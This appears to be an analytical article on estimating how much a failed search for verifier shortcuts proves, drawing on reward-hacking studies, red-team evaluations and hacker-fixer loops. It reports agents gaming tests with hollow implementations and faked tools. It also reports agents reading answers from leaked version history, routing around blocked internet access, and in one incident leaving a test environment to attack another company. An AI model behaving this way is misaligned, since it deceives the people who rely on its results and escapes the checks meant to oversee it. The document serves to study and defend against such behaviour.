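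The alternative to "no shortcut" therefore has to be "a shortcut of any kind", and d has to be the average detection rate across the kinds, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose that a shortcut in the sales report, if there is one, is equally likely to involve stored answers or scheduling, and that the prober finds 95% of stored-answer shortcuts and 5% of scheduling ones. Then d = 0.5, and a null result lowers the retailer's estimate of the chance that a shortcut exists from 50% to 33%. Scheduling shortcuts make up 95% of that remaining risk. A second null result from the same probe would lower the estimate only to 31%, while one from a different probe with a 50% chance of finding whatever was left would lower it to 20%.

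Mayo also objects that Bayes factors don't account for how the data were selected. Suppose a contractor runs four probes, each with an independent 50% chance of finding a shortcut if there is one, and shows the client only a probe that found nothing. If a shortcut exists, the chance that at least one of the four probes finds nothing is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. The client thinks the specification has passed a test with 50% severity, but the severity is only 6%.

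Mayo is replying to van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who accept that a Bayes factor does not depend on how severe the test was. The dispute matters less for a client who knows what the contractor did. A Bayesian client should then work out the probability that the contractor would have an empty probe to show, which is also 94%. On either view, the client needs a list of every probe anyone ran.

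### Counting failed attempts

Clients rarely know d, but they often know how many attempts the prober made. Let p be the chance that a single attempt finds a shortcut. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1−p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the more surprising n failures would be. Setting this chance equal to 5% and solving for p gives the exact 95% upper bound:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

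If p were above this bound, n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. For small p, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

| Failed attempts n | Exact 95% upper bound on p | Rule of three (3/n) |
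|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 49 | 5.9% | 6.1% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who read of an operation without complications, but only for more than 30 patients. The first row shows why the rule needs a restriction. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, Richard Browne suggests the correction 3/(n + 1.7), which is easy to remember and gives 64% for three attempts, close to the exact 63%.

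Three failures in three attempts are compatible with a prober that succeeds more than half the time. Some published experiments with agents use this few attempts.

The bound is easy to confuse with the chance that a shortcut exists. It limits p, the prober's success rate per attempt, and p may be small because no shortcut exists or because the shortcut is hard to find. The connection to the Bayesian formula is:

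d = 1 − (1−p)ⁿ

Here p is the chance that a single attempt finds a shortcut when one exists, and d is the chance that at least one attempt does. If p is 5%, three attempts give d = 14% and 49 attempts give d = 92%. If p is 0.1%, 520 attempts give only d = 41%. A string of failures sets an upper limit on p, but showing that d is high requires a lower limit on p for cases where a shortcut exists, which no number of failures can provide.

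The bound also assumes that the same searcher made all the attempts independently and under the same conditions. A model that tries 49 variations on stored answers has not made 49 independent attempts. A bound on the prober's success rate does not apply to the agent if the agent is a different model, has more time or can read files that the prober couldn't.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make a similar point about red teaming, the practice of attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses. They treat the attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful, as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which goals the attacker pursues, what resources and information the attacker has, and how the researchers combine attempts. A prober that succeeds on 5% of single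 attempts will succeed at least once in 50 independent attempts 92% of the time, so both figures describe the same prober. Comparing one prober's single-attempt rate with another's best-of-50 rate is like comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another, an example from the paper. A client who quotes a bound should therefore say what one attempt was, who made it and what the prober could see.

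### Why a good probe beats a large one

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that getting more evidence by improving the probe often takes far less effort than making more attempts. The paper is a July preprint by a single author at the research group of APIsec, a security company. Its mathematics is simple enough to check by hand.

Kaur's subject is the safety testing of AI models, where an evaluator sends a model a set of harmful requests and counts the harmful answers. The evidential ceiling of an evaluation is the largest factor by which a single result can shift the odds between "elevated risk" and "acceptable risk" within a given testing budget. Let q1 be the chance that one trial produces a harmful answer if the risk is elevated, and q0 the same chance if the risk is acceptable. If n independent trials find nothing, the odds of elevated risk change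 by the factor:

Λ = [(1−q1)/(1−q0)]ⁿ

This is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the null result under elevated risk divided by its probability under acceptable risk. A ratio of 1 means the result should not change belief, and smaller ratios mean stronger evidence of safety. With n = 1, q1 = d and q0 = 0, the ratio equals the factor 1−d from the start of this section.

AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. Suppose that a risky model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of such requests and an acceptable one to 0.05%. A clean result on all 520 then has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which lowers a 50% chance that the model is risky only to 44%. Kaur compares this with a single campaign by a skilled attacker who would succeed against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. If that campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 1/9, and the 50% chance falls to 10%. A clean result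 on AdvBench-style requests would need about 4,400 of them to have the same effect. These rates are illustrative, not measured.

A failed campaign is evidence that a model is acceptable only if the attacker succeeds more often against risky models than against acceptable ones. If the attacker succeeds against 90% of both, the ratio is 1 and a failed campaign provides no evidence either way. If the rates are 90% and 85%, five failed campaigns in a row give a ratio of 0.13, which is weaker evidence than one failure by an attacker with rates of 90% and 10%.

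q0 depends on which task specifications the client would accept. If the client would accept only a specification with no shortcuts, and somebody confirms every find, then q0 = 0. But many clients would also accept a specification whose only shortcuts are beyond the agent they plan to use. A prober with permissions the agent will never have may break acceptable and unacceptable specifications about equally often, so its occasional failures are weak evidence of which kind the client has. BenchJack's rule that exploits may use only what a model can see and do in a normal run helps keep q0 low.

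Kaur also derives how small the ratio has to be from the costs of a mistake. Let L be the cost of going ahead when a problem exists, divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. Going ahead is worthwhile if the odds after the test are at most 1/L. For a client with q0 = 0, this becomes a requirement on the probe:

d ≥ 1 − 1/(L × prior odds)

If a wrong sales report would cost the retailer 20 times as much as a delay, and there is a 50% prior probability that a shortcut exists, the probe needs a probability d = 0.95 of finding an existing shortcut. If the prior is 15%, d = 0.72 is enough. Both figures assume that the agent would use any shortcut that exists. If it might do the task as intended anyway, the retailer can accept a weaker probe.

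### A hundred attempts can be one trial

The n in these formulas counts independent trials, and Kaur warns that miscounting them is the most likely way to misuse the framework in the evaluator's favor. A skilled prober uses each failure to choose the next attempt. If the prober starts from a wrong idea about how the verifier works, a hundred attempts may all fail for the same reason. Kaur therefore counts the whole adaptive campaign as one trial. A second trial must start over with a different operator or random seed, and without access to anything learned in the first campaign.

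If a client counts 100 failed attempts as 100 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the success rate per attempt is 3%. If the client counts them as one campaign, the same formula with n = 1 gives an upper bound of 95% on the success rate per campaign, so the client learns almost nothing from the count. The campaign may still be strong evidence, because adapting to failures may have given it a high d, but the client then has to show that d is high without relying on the number of attempts.

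Attempts that don't adapt can also depend on one another. Test authors often write many variants of a few templates, and if one variant fails, the others are more likely to fail too. The standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between them. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 attempts count as roughly 153 independent ones. Kaur describes this as a rough guide and recommends modeling the dependence directly where it matters.

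### Planting shortcuts to measure detection

A client can check a probe with positive controls, as medical laboratories check a test by running it on samples known to be positive. The client plants shortcuts in several specifications, gives them to the prober without saying where the shortcuts are, and counts how many the prober finds. The share found is an estimate of d. Kaur asks evaluators to report this kind of measurement and observes that almost none do, although laboratories routinely build the reference models it requires.

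Suppose a prober finds 16 of 20 planted shortcuts. The estimated detection rate d is 0.8, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. From a prior of 50%, a null result on the real specification would leave a 5% to 30% chance that a shortcut exists. If the prober finds all 20, the exact 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 14%. To support a claim that d is at least 0.95, the client needs 59 planted shortcuts with no misses, and a claim of at least 0.99 needs 299.

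The controls should resemble the real task, and the prober should have the same time, tools and view of the verifier in both. The client should also include specifications that have passed other checks and contain no planted shortcut, to see how often the prober raises a false alarm. The value of d can fall after the client repairs a specification in response to a probe, so an earlier estimate may no longer apply.

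Two projects from 2026 provide much of what is needed to plant shortcuts. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) wraps an existing task in a layer containing shortcuts that the researchers chose. A program checks every action and flags any use of a planted shortcut, so nobody has to judge afterward whether the agent cheated. The tasks were text-based games. In the single-player games, the agent could find a file with the solution or exploit a bug in the game's source code. In the two-player games, it could read or edit its opponent's instructions.

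*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applies the method to the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. A script gives each task an extra folder containing the reference solution and the tests, and file watchers record any access to them. The script works on any task in the same format, so a client with such tasks could produce controls with little effort.

Both projects measure how often agents use a planted shortcut while working on the task, which is different from how often a prober finds one when told to look. In the Terminal-Bench version, GPT-5.6 Sol used a planted shortcut in 34.5% of runs with the ordinary task prompt, in 15.9% with a general instruction to avoid vulnerabilities, and in none with an instruction not to access solution or test files. The planted shortcuts were the same in all three conditions, so the falling rates reflect the agent's willingness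 to use them. Estimating d would require running the same tasks with a prober told to find a shortcut, and neither paper reports such a run.

The agents' rates help estimate residual risk, which is the chance that a shortcut remains multiplied by the chance that the agent uses a remaining shortcut. If the first is 17% and the second is 34.5%, the residual risk is about 6%. But the 34.5% comes from a planted folder of answers, which may be much easier to find, or more tempting, than any shortcut the probe missed.

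Roth, Bercovich and Efroni call their measurement "sound but not complete". Every flag corresponds to a real access, but an agent that exploits some other weakness in the task counts as honest. If a client adapts the method, a prober that misses the planted shortcut but finds a real one nobody knew about would count as having failed, so somebody should read the prober's reports as well as the flags.

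### Planted shortcuts are the easier kind

People can only plant shortcuts they have thought of. A prober that thinks along similar lines, or has learned from published lists of past exploits, will tend to find these more easily than shortcuts nobody has thought of. A planted folder of answers is also easy to notice. The measured d is therefore probably too high for the unforeseen shortcuts that worry the client most.

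Results for one kind of shortcut may not carry over even to another known kind. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni ran four of their models on two other evaluations of cheating. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks in the first, where they could pass only by special-casing tests that contradict the specification, and on at most 2% in the second. GLM-5.2 used the planted shortcuts in Terminal-Bench more often than the other three models but cheated least in the first evaluation. These figures again measure how often models used shortcuts, and a prober told to cheat might be more consistent, but they are a reason not to assume that a prober that finds answer files will also find gaps in a schedule.

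The error can be large. Suppose the prober finds 90% of planted shortcuts. If this rate held for all shortcuts, a null result would lower a client's estimate of the chance that a shortcut exists from 50% to 9%. Now suppose that half of all real shortcuts are a kind nobody would think to plant, and that the prober finds only 10% of those. Then the overall detection rate, d, is 0.5, and the chance that a shortcut remains after a null result is 33%. The client can't tell from experiments with planted shortcuts which situation is real.

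Better controls can narrow the gap. The client can take a carefully checked specification and delete one requirement along with its test, so that the prober has to notice something is missing, as it would with the evening sales. Shortcuts discovered only after a task was in use make even better controls, because at least one careful person overlooked them, although a model may have read about them in training. Both methods depend on requirements or shortcuts that somebody eventually identified, so the client should treat the resulting d as an optimistic estimate.

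### Is the calculation empty?

A skeptic could object that d is unknowable. If controls measure it only for shortcuts that people have thought of, and counting failures can't measure it at all, then the client has put a guess into a formula and obtained another guess that only looks more precise. The prior π is often a guess too.

The objection is right about the precision, and nobody should report a 17% chance that a shortcut remains as though it were a measurement. But the client has to decide whether to delegate the task, and any decision based on a null result assumes something about d. Suppose a client starts at even odds that a shortcut exists and lowers the risk to 5% after a null result. By the formula, this client is assuming that d is about 0.95, which means that a model searching for an hour would find 19 out of 20 shortcuts, including ones like the afternoon job. Most people would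 hesitate to claim that, although they might write "probed, no problems found" in a report.

A client who is unsure of d can still do the calculation, because for a single probe only the expected value of d matters. If the client thinks 0.8 and 0.3 are equally likely, they can use the average, 0.55, and a null result then lowers a 50% prior to 31%.

A client who avoids guessing and assumes the most cautious value, d = 0, would learn nothing from any null result and would have no reason to value one, even from an excellent prober. Statisticians have also debated whether to guess or assume the worst about events that have not happened yet. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and recommends using all the available information to form a prior. The paper warns that supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting advice,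 and that cautious upper bounds can backfire when somebody uses them in a later decision.

Being candid about d means stating a value and the reason for it, so that others can dispute the value. A client with good controls might defend 0.8 for familiar shortcuts and 0.3 overall, and could then say that the null result lowered the odds of a shortcut by 30%. Someone who starts from a different π can apply the same reduction to their own odds.

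## Shortcuts the prober does not think of

A client who puts d at 0.8 for familiar shortcuts and 0.3 overall expects the prober to miss most of the unfamiliar ones. More attempts may not help, because a prober can only try deliveries it can think of.

### Coverage

Call the deliveries a prober can think of its range. Coverage, κ, is the chance that the range contains a shortcut if the specification allows one. Let p be the chance that a single attempt finds a shortcut that lies within the range. With n independent attempts, the detection probability is:

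d = κ × (1 − (1−p)ⁿ)

As n grows, d approaches κ but never exceeds it. The prober has no chance of detecting a shortcut outside its range, however many attempts it makes. The table assumes κ = 70%, p = 5% and a prior of 50%.

| Failed attempts n | Detection probability d | Chance that a shortcut remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 49% |
| 10 | 28% | 42% |
| 100 | 69.6% | 23.3% |
| 1,000 | 70.0% | 23.1% |

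The first 100 attempts halve the risk, and the next 900 hardly change it. The client can't see this, because failed attempts look the same whether the prober has run out of ideas or the specification is sound.

A language model gives almost any text some probability, but a shortcut's probability can be too small for probing to find it. If a model would propose the afternoon job once in a million attempts, a thousand attempts would have only a 0.1% chance of finding it, which is no use to the retailer. Zhong and colleagues report a case of this kind from a benchmark of programs for graphics processors. In 49 attempts on one task, blind probers never found a shortcut that verifier-aware probers found twice, although finding it did not strictly require seeing the source code.

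### Working from a list of known types

Many probers start from a list of known weaknesses, such as BenchJack's eight classes of flaw. *Terminal Wrench* sorts its 3,632 exploit runs into eleven overlapping categories. The most common, with 2,243 runs, is the hollow implementation, which passes the tests but contains no real logic. Another 849 runs are classed as constraint loopholes, which satisfy the letter of the specification but violate its intent. That description fits nearly every shortcut, so it would not help a prober decide where to look.

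More specific entries have the opposite problem. One task in the same audit asks the agent to set up a virtual display on a server so that a standard query tool reports three screen resolutions. Agents found three independent ways to pass without a working display. They installed packages with the right names but no real contents, started a dummy process that looked like the display server, or replaced the query tool with a script that printed the expected answer. A list with an entry for replaced tools would lead a prober to only the last of these. All three fake a sign that the display exists, so a prober looking for ways to fake such signs might have found them all.

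These lists also contain only shortcuts that somebody has already found, so they don't help probers find a type that everyone has missed. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, acknowledge the same limit in the judge models that their company, Poolside, uses to detect cheating. These judges catch only the forms of cheating the company already knows about.

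The audit behind these examples used three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on tasks from five public collections. The models probed blind and were told to cheat. Of the 4,848 runs that passed, a judge model removed about a quarter because they had solved the task honestly. The researchers manually checked the first 49 tasks with a confirmed exploit and found no false positives.

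Published totals for the audit differ. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, from October 2026, reports 409 exploitable tasks out of 1,860, or 22%. Zhong and colleagues, in June, reported 323 out of 1,968, or 16%, for the same 3,632 exploit runs. The larger task total counts 108 tasks twice because the collections overlap. Neither paper explains why the number of exploitable tasks rose. Both count 238 exploitable tasks in SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks, so the whole increase is in the Terminal-Bench family. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, the count rose from 13 to 47 of 89 tasks. The higher count is another reason to treat 15% as a minimum when choosing a prior.

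### Different methods find different faults

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports two kinds of probe on Terminal-Bench-Science, whose verifiers check scientific results such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. In the first, an agent spent up to an hour on each task, with instructions to work out how the grader behaved, build a stand-in for it and try at least three families of attack. The agent finished 61 tasks and passed none of them.

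The second probe automatically mutated the reference outputs for 40 tasks, producing 780 damaged outputs, for instance by rescaling values, adding noise or shuffling rows. Five of the 40 verifiers accepted clearly wrong outputs. The attacking agent had finished its attempts on four of these five tasks without finding a way to pass. One of the five verifiers checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it accepted tables in which every location was missing.

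Rajan's explanation is that attackers look for shortcuts a model could take, while mutation finds loose tolerances and fields the verifier never reads. The agent had only one attempt per task, so further attempts might have found some of the five. Mutation also starts from the correct answer, which a working agent doesn't have. One verifier accepted a map with all its values multiplied by 1.34, but an agent could exploit this only if it could already produce most of the map. Leaving out the unchecked locations is a more practical shortcut.

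Expert review can miss shortcuts too. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, spent 404 engineer-hours fixing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 of the tasks in the new version, once without seeing the tests and once with access to them, and confirmed a shortcut in 23. In one, the model replaced a general query rewriter with a table of the 16 queries used in the tests.

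### Wrong work that does not look like cheating

A prober looking for ways to cheat may overlook mistakes that an agent could make while trying to do the job. Rajan examined the recorded runs that researchers had used to train the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. They had kept each run because its patch, the proposed change to the code, passed the task's tests. Rajan ran 873 of these patches and their reference fixes on inputs written by another model. Of these patches, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix on a case that the bug report described.

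Many of these differences were harmless, such as a different ordering of results. A reviewing model judged 60 of the patches, or 6.9% of the 873, to be wrong fixes. When a second model also reviewed them, the rate was 6.4% if both models had to call a patch wrong and 10.5% if either one was enough. No person labeled the cases, so the rate depends on the models' judgment.

One wrong patch recognized the random seeds in the tests and returned prepared answers, which any prober would count as cheating. Others look more like carelessness. One dropped the security checks from a service that issues login tokens, and another loaded only 400 of the 589 required components. These are still shortcuts, because they passed the tests but a client would not accept them. A prober asked for ways to cheat would have little reason to suggest leaving out 189 of the required components.

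Shortcuts can also come from the data. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, built three tasks in which an agent has to predict values in a table. In one, many rows come from the same source, such as a user or device, and the value to predict is:

y = (a part the agent can learn from the features) + (an offset for the source) + noise

About 40% of the variance in y comes from the learnable part, 40% from the offset and 20% from noise. The offset has no relation to the features, so a model that uses only the features can explain only the first 40%. But the same sources appear in both the training data and the public test data. An agent can average the training values for each source, which recovers the offset and brings the error close to the noise level. This shortcut fails on a hidden test set whose rows come from new sources.

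The basic instructions forbid using the test answers or changing the evaluator, and this shortcut does neither. A prober who read the verifier would see that it computes the error correctly. The problem is the choice of test rows, just as the retailer's problem was the choice of 30 days without late sales.

Across seven agents and all three tasks, the judge models classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the task with repeated sources and 16.3% on one where the labels were coin flips. Half the runs included an instruction that gains from leakage, duplication or overlapping sources do not count, which lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

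The two judge models agreed on 93.6% of runs. Each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25 mostly difficult cases with usable labels, so the exact rates are less certain than the overall pattern. In 43% of the runs that both judges called reward hacking, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful method. An agent may therefore take such a shortcut because it considers it good modeling, and a prober who asks "how could I cheat here?" may not think of it. Prasad and colleagues did not test probers, however, and statisticians know these forms of leakage well, so a prober with statistical training might find them easily.

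### Where the task ends

A prober also makes assumptions about what the agent can reach. In SWE-bench, the 2023 predecessor of SWE-bench Pro, agents must fix real bugs in public software projects. Each task contains a copy of the project from before the fix, but the copies also contained later version history, including the fix itself. Someone reported this on the benchmark's public issue tracker in September 2025, after about two years of public use. The maintainers had written code to hide the later history and believed that it worked.

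A prober who shared this belief would have tried to write wrong patches that pass the tests. No number of these attempts would have revealed that the agent could look up the right patch.

In May 2026, Adams and colleagues at Poolside described the same leak in SWE-bench Pro. During a training run, their agent's score had jumped by 20% over a weekend because it was reading the answers in the version history. They found the same leak in Multi-SWE-bench and partial versions of it in two related benchmarks. After they removed the history, agents looked for the projects on GitHub, where the public code is stored. When they blocked GitHub, agents tried web archives and package registries. Poolside found the problem because the score looked suspicious, but a client with a single task has no earlier scores to compare.

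Jain's undated article from the coding-tool company Cursor, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, estimates how much these openings matter. Cursor reran SWE-bench Pro after removing the version history and blocking most internet access. Claude Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Blocking the internet can also hinder honest work, so cheating may not explain the whole drop. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. A client who had tested only Opus 4.6 with and without these restrictions might have concluded that the openings were harmless.

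Agents can also look for information about the test itself. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes a case from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches. After processing about 30 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), agents began to recognize that they were being tested and searched online for the benchmark's specification.

A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a six-day study of the incident on OpenAI's premises. According to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, the investigators found that much of the agents' discussion was about tricking an automated scorer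 into accepting solutions to "impossible" challenges. The attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". A prober who searched only the task's files would not have considered another company's computers.

BenchJack's rule limits exploits to what is possible in a normal run, so applying it requires knowing what a normal run allows. In these cases, the people in charge were wrong about that. A client can rely less on this knowledge by denying access by default. Cursor's stricter setup gives the agent a project with no earlier history and lets it reach only an approved list of package registries. The client then has to check a short list of permissions instead of imagining every place an answer might be. This works only if the agent can't get around the restrictions, and the Hugging Face incident shows that a client can't take that for granted either.

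### What the author and the prober both assume

The retailer and the second model both assumed that the day's sales are complete when the report job starts. Neither wrote this down, and the prober did not question it. Two people or models can have the same oversight without communicating, so using a separate prober may not guard against the author's oversights.

Software engineers tested a similar hope in the 1980s. They proposed having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the outputs, expecting the teams' mistakes to be independent. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from one specification, then ran every version on a million test inputs. The versions were individually very reliable, but they failed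 on the same input far more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight did on two inputs.

Eckhardt and Lee had explained in 1985 how this can happen without any contact between the teams. Their argument also applies to probers. Let m be the chance that a prober misses a particular shortcut. If two similar probers work separately, they both miss it with probability m². Some shortcuts are harder to find than others, so m varies, and the average chance that both probers miss is:

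E[m²] = (E[m])² + Var(m)

E[m] is the average of m over all the shortcuts that might exist, and Var(m) is its variance. If every shortcut were equally hard to find, the variance would be zero and the misses would be independent. Otherwise, both probers miss the same shortcut more often than they would if their misses were independent.

Suppose, as before, that stored-answer and scheduling shortcuts are equally likely, and that a prober misses 5% of the first kind and 95% of the second. One prober then misses half of all shortcuts. If misses were independent, two probers with these miss rates would both miss a shortcut 25% of the time, but they actually do so (0.05² + 0.95²)/2, or 45%, of the time. The second prober adds very little, even if they are a different person who has never seen the first one's work.

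Language models also make many of the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one dataset, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random errors would match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Nobody has shown that the same correlation holds for ideas about shortcuts, but these results make it unwise to assume that a model from another company will have different blind spots, especially if a model also wrote the specification.

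### Using many different probers

An obvious response is to use many probers that differ as much as possible. Even repeating the same one helps somewhat. In Rajan's audit of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, three runs of Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same prompt found shortcuts in 28, 29 and 28 tasks, and in 35 tasks combined. Rajan's totals imply that all three runs succeeded on 21 tasks, only two on 8 and only one on 6. Each run missed about a fifth of the tasks that at least one run could exploit. This count excludes tasks that no run could exploit.

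Changing what the prober knew made a larger difference. The prompt in those runs included the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and without them the same model found shortcuts in only 14 to 18 tasks. Rajan excluded nearly a third of the passing patches in these runs from the count because they were copies of the correct fix. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, found shortcuts in 11 tasks even with the excerpt.

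Models also differ in whether they search for shortcuts at all. In *Terminal Wrench*, 2,146 of Claude Opus 4.6's attack runs passed the verifier, and in 1,027 of those the model had solved the task honestly, despite its instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so in 38 of its 1,533 passing runs. An honest solution is weak evidence about whether a shortcut exists, so a client who counts failed attempts should leave such runs out.

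Research on security flaws gives some idea of how often separate searchers find the same thing. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of more than 200 secretly held flaws, estimated that outsiders find and publish about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 4,300 flaws and estimated that 15% to 20% of them have at least two independent discoverers within a year.

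The estimates differ partly because RAND could count only rediscoveries that became public, while *Taking Stock* used records in which several people had reported the same flaw. In both, when one searcher found a flaw, usually nobody else reported it within a year. Adding probers is therefore worthwhile, since a new one is likely to find something different. But any single null result is doubtful, since a prober who would miss most of what others find can easily miss a shortcut. The comparison is loose because security researchers divide their attention among millions of lines of code, while a prober can concentrate on one task.

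Probers help most if they are good at different things. Littlewood and Miller extended the earlier theory to teams that use different methods in 1989. If probers A and B miss a given shortcut with probabilities m_A and m_B, the average chance that both miss is:

E[m_A × m_B] = E[m_A] × E[m_B] + Cov(m_A, m_B)

The covariance is negative if the shortcuts that are hard for A to find tend to be easy for B. Suppose the retailer's first prober misses 5% of stored-answer shortcuts and 95% of scheduling ones, while a second prober misses 95% and 5%. The chance that both miss a shortcut is 0.05 × 0.95, or 4.8%, compared with 45% for two probers of the first kind. If neither prober found a shortcut, the retailer's estimate of the chance that one exists would fall from 50% to 4.5%. Rajan's attacking agent and mutation script are a real pair with different strengths, though nobody has measured their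 covariance.

The calculation assumes that only the two kinds of shortcut the retailer has listed are possible. Suppose instead that each prober finds 60% of shortcuts, but no available prober can find 15% of them. The table compares this case with fully independent probers, again starting from a 50% chance that a shortcut exists.

| Probers that found nothing | Risk left if all misses are independent | Risk left if 15% of shortcuts are beyond every prober |
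|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 14.6% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 13.0% |

A client who treats ten null results as independent would be almost certain that no shortcut exists, while the true risk could be 13%. The 15% is only an illustration. Capture-recapture can use the overlap between probers' finds to help estimate how many shortcuts remain within their reach, but it can't estimate how many exist that none of them could find.

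The most useful additional prober may be someone who knows the work and has never seen the verifier. An employee on the evening shift would probably ask what happens to sales after the afternoon run. The retailer could get this advice in a short conversation, but would first have to think of describing the new schedule to someone on that shift.

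## Agents that search more widely than the prober

A shortcut that every prober missed does harm only if an agent uses it. The danger therefore depends on both how good the probe was and how the agent's search compares with the prober's.

### A model of the gap

Suppose a specification allows one shortcut. As before, the prober makes n attempts, each with a chance p of finding it. Let m be the agent's number of attempts and q its chance per attempt. An attempt is any approach the agent tries out, so one run may contain several. If all the attempts are independent, the chance G that the prober misses the shortcut and the agent then finds it is:

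G = (1−p)ⁿ × (1 − (1−q)ᵐ)

With p = 0.001, a prober that makes 100 attempts misses the shortcut 90% of the time. With q = 0.01, an agent finds it within 100 attempts 63% of the time. The product is G = 57%, so in more than half of such cases the prober reports a null result to the client and the agent then finds the shortcut.

The client doesn't know how well hidden a shortcut is, but can still ask how large G could get. Let the search ratio be r = mq/(np), the agent's expected number of finds divided by the prober's. For small p and q, G is close to e^(−np) × (1 − e^(−r·np)). Choosing the value of np that makes this as large as possible gives:

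max G = r/(1+r) × (1+r)^(−1/r)

| Search ratio r | Highest chance that the prober misses and the agent finds |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 3.5% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 95% |

Even an agent with no advantage (r = 1) has up to a 25% chance of finding a shortcut that the prober missed. The chance is highest when each has a 50% chance of finding the shortcut. If the shortcut is easier to find, the prober usually catches it, and if it is harder, the agent usually misses it too. A prober that searches ten times as hard as the agent reduces this maximum to 3.5%. These figures assume that a shortcut exists. The residual risk is lower because the specification may be sound and the agent may not use what it finds.

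The search ratio can also be written as r = (m/n) × (q/p). An agent that makes more attempts than the prober raises m/n. A more capable agent, or one with information the prober lacked, raises q/p. If the prober could not have found the shortcut, p is zero and r is infinite, so only the agent's chance of finding it matters.

### The hacker-fixer loop

Two studies from 2026 measured such gaps by letting weaker models probe and repair verifiers and then having stronger models attack the result. Both used a procedure that Zhong and colleagues introduced in June as the hacker-fixer loop. It assigns three roles to language models: a hacker, which is a prober in the terms used here, a fixer and a solver. The basic version works as follows:

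1. The solver tries to do the original task honestly. If it fails four times, the researchers drop the task.
2. The prober tries to pass the verifier without doing the work. It gets up to three attempts per round and can read a summary of its earlier failures in that round.
3. If an attempt passes, the fixer studies the record of it and changes the verifier to block it.
4. The solver attempts the task honestly against the changed verifier. If it passes, the change stays. If it fails, the loop discards the change, and the fixer tries again with the record of the failure.
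5. The prober attacks the changed verifier in the next round.

The loop ends after ten rounds, or earlier if all three attempts in a round fail, in which case it labels the verifier "robust". The label therefore means only that three attempts failed, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 63% per attempt, as calculated earlier. Zhong and colleagues define the label more narrowly, as robust "against the current hacker".

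They also tried two additions to the basic loop. One gives the prober the verifier's source code. The other is a shared pool of repairs, so a repair made for one task can reach every other task that uses the same verifier code.

### Robust against one model and open to another

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on KernelBench, where each task is to write a graphics processor (GPU) program that computes the same result as a reference program, but faster. The verifier compares the outputs, times both programs and reports the speedup. Gemini 3 Flash acted as prober and fixer. The attackers in the final test were two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

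The researchers evaluated the hardening on only one task, square matrix multiplication, because all the hardened tasks use the same verifier code. They told each attacker to reach the highest speedup by any means, without showing it the verifier, and collected 49 attempts from each. They scored the same submissions against each version of the verifier. An attack succeeded if the verifier accepted the output and reported at least a twelvefold speedup. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

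| How the verifier was hardened | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 76% | 61% |
| Blind prober | 20% | 61% |
| Blind prober, shared repairs | 0% | 6% |
| Verifier-aware prober | 0% | 0% |
| Verifier-aware prober, shared repairs | 0% | 0% |

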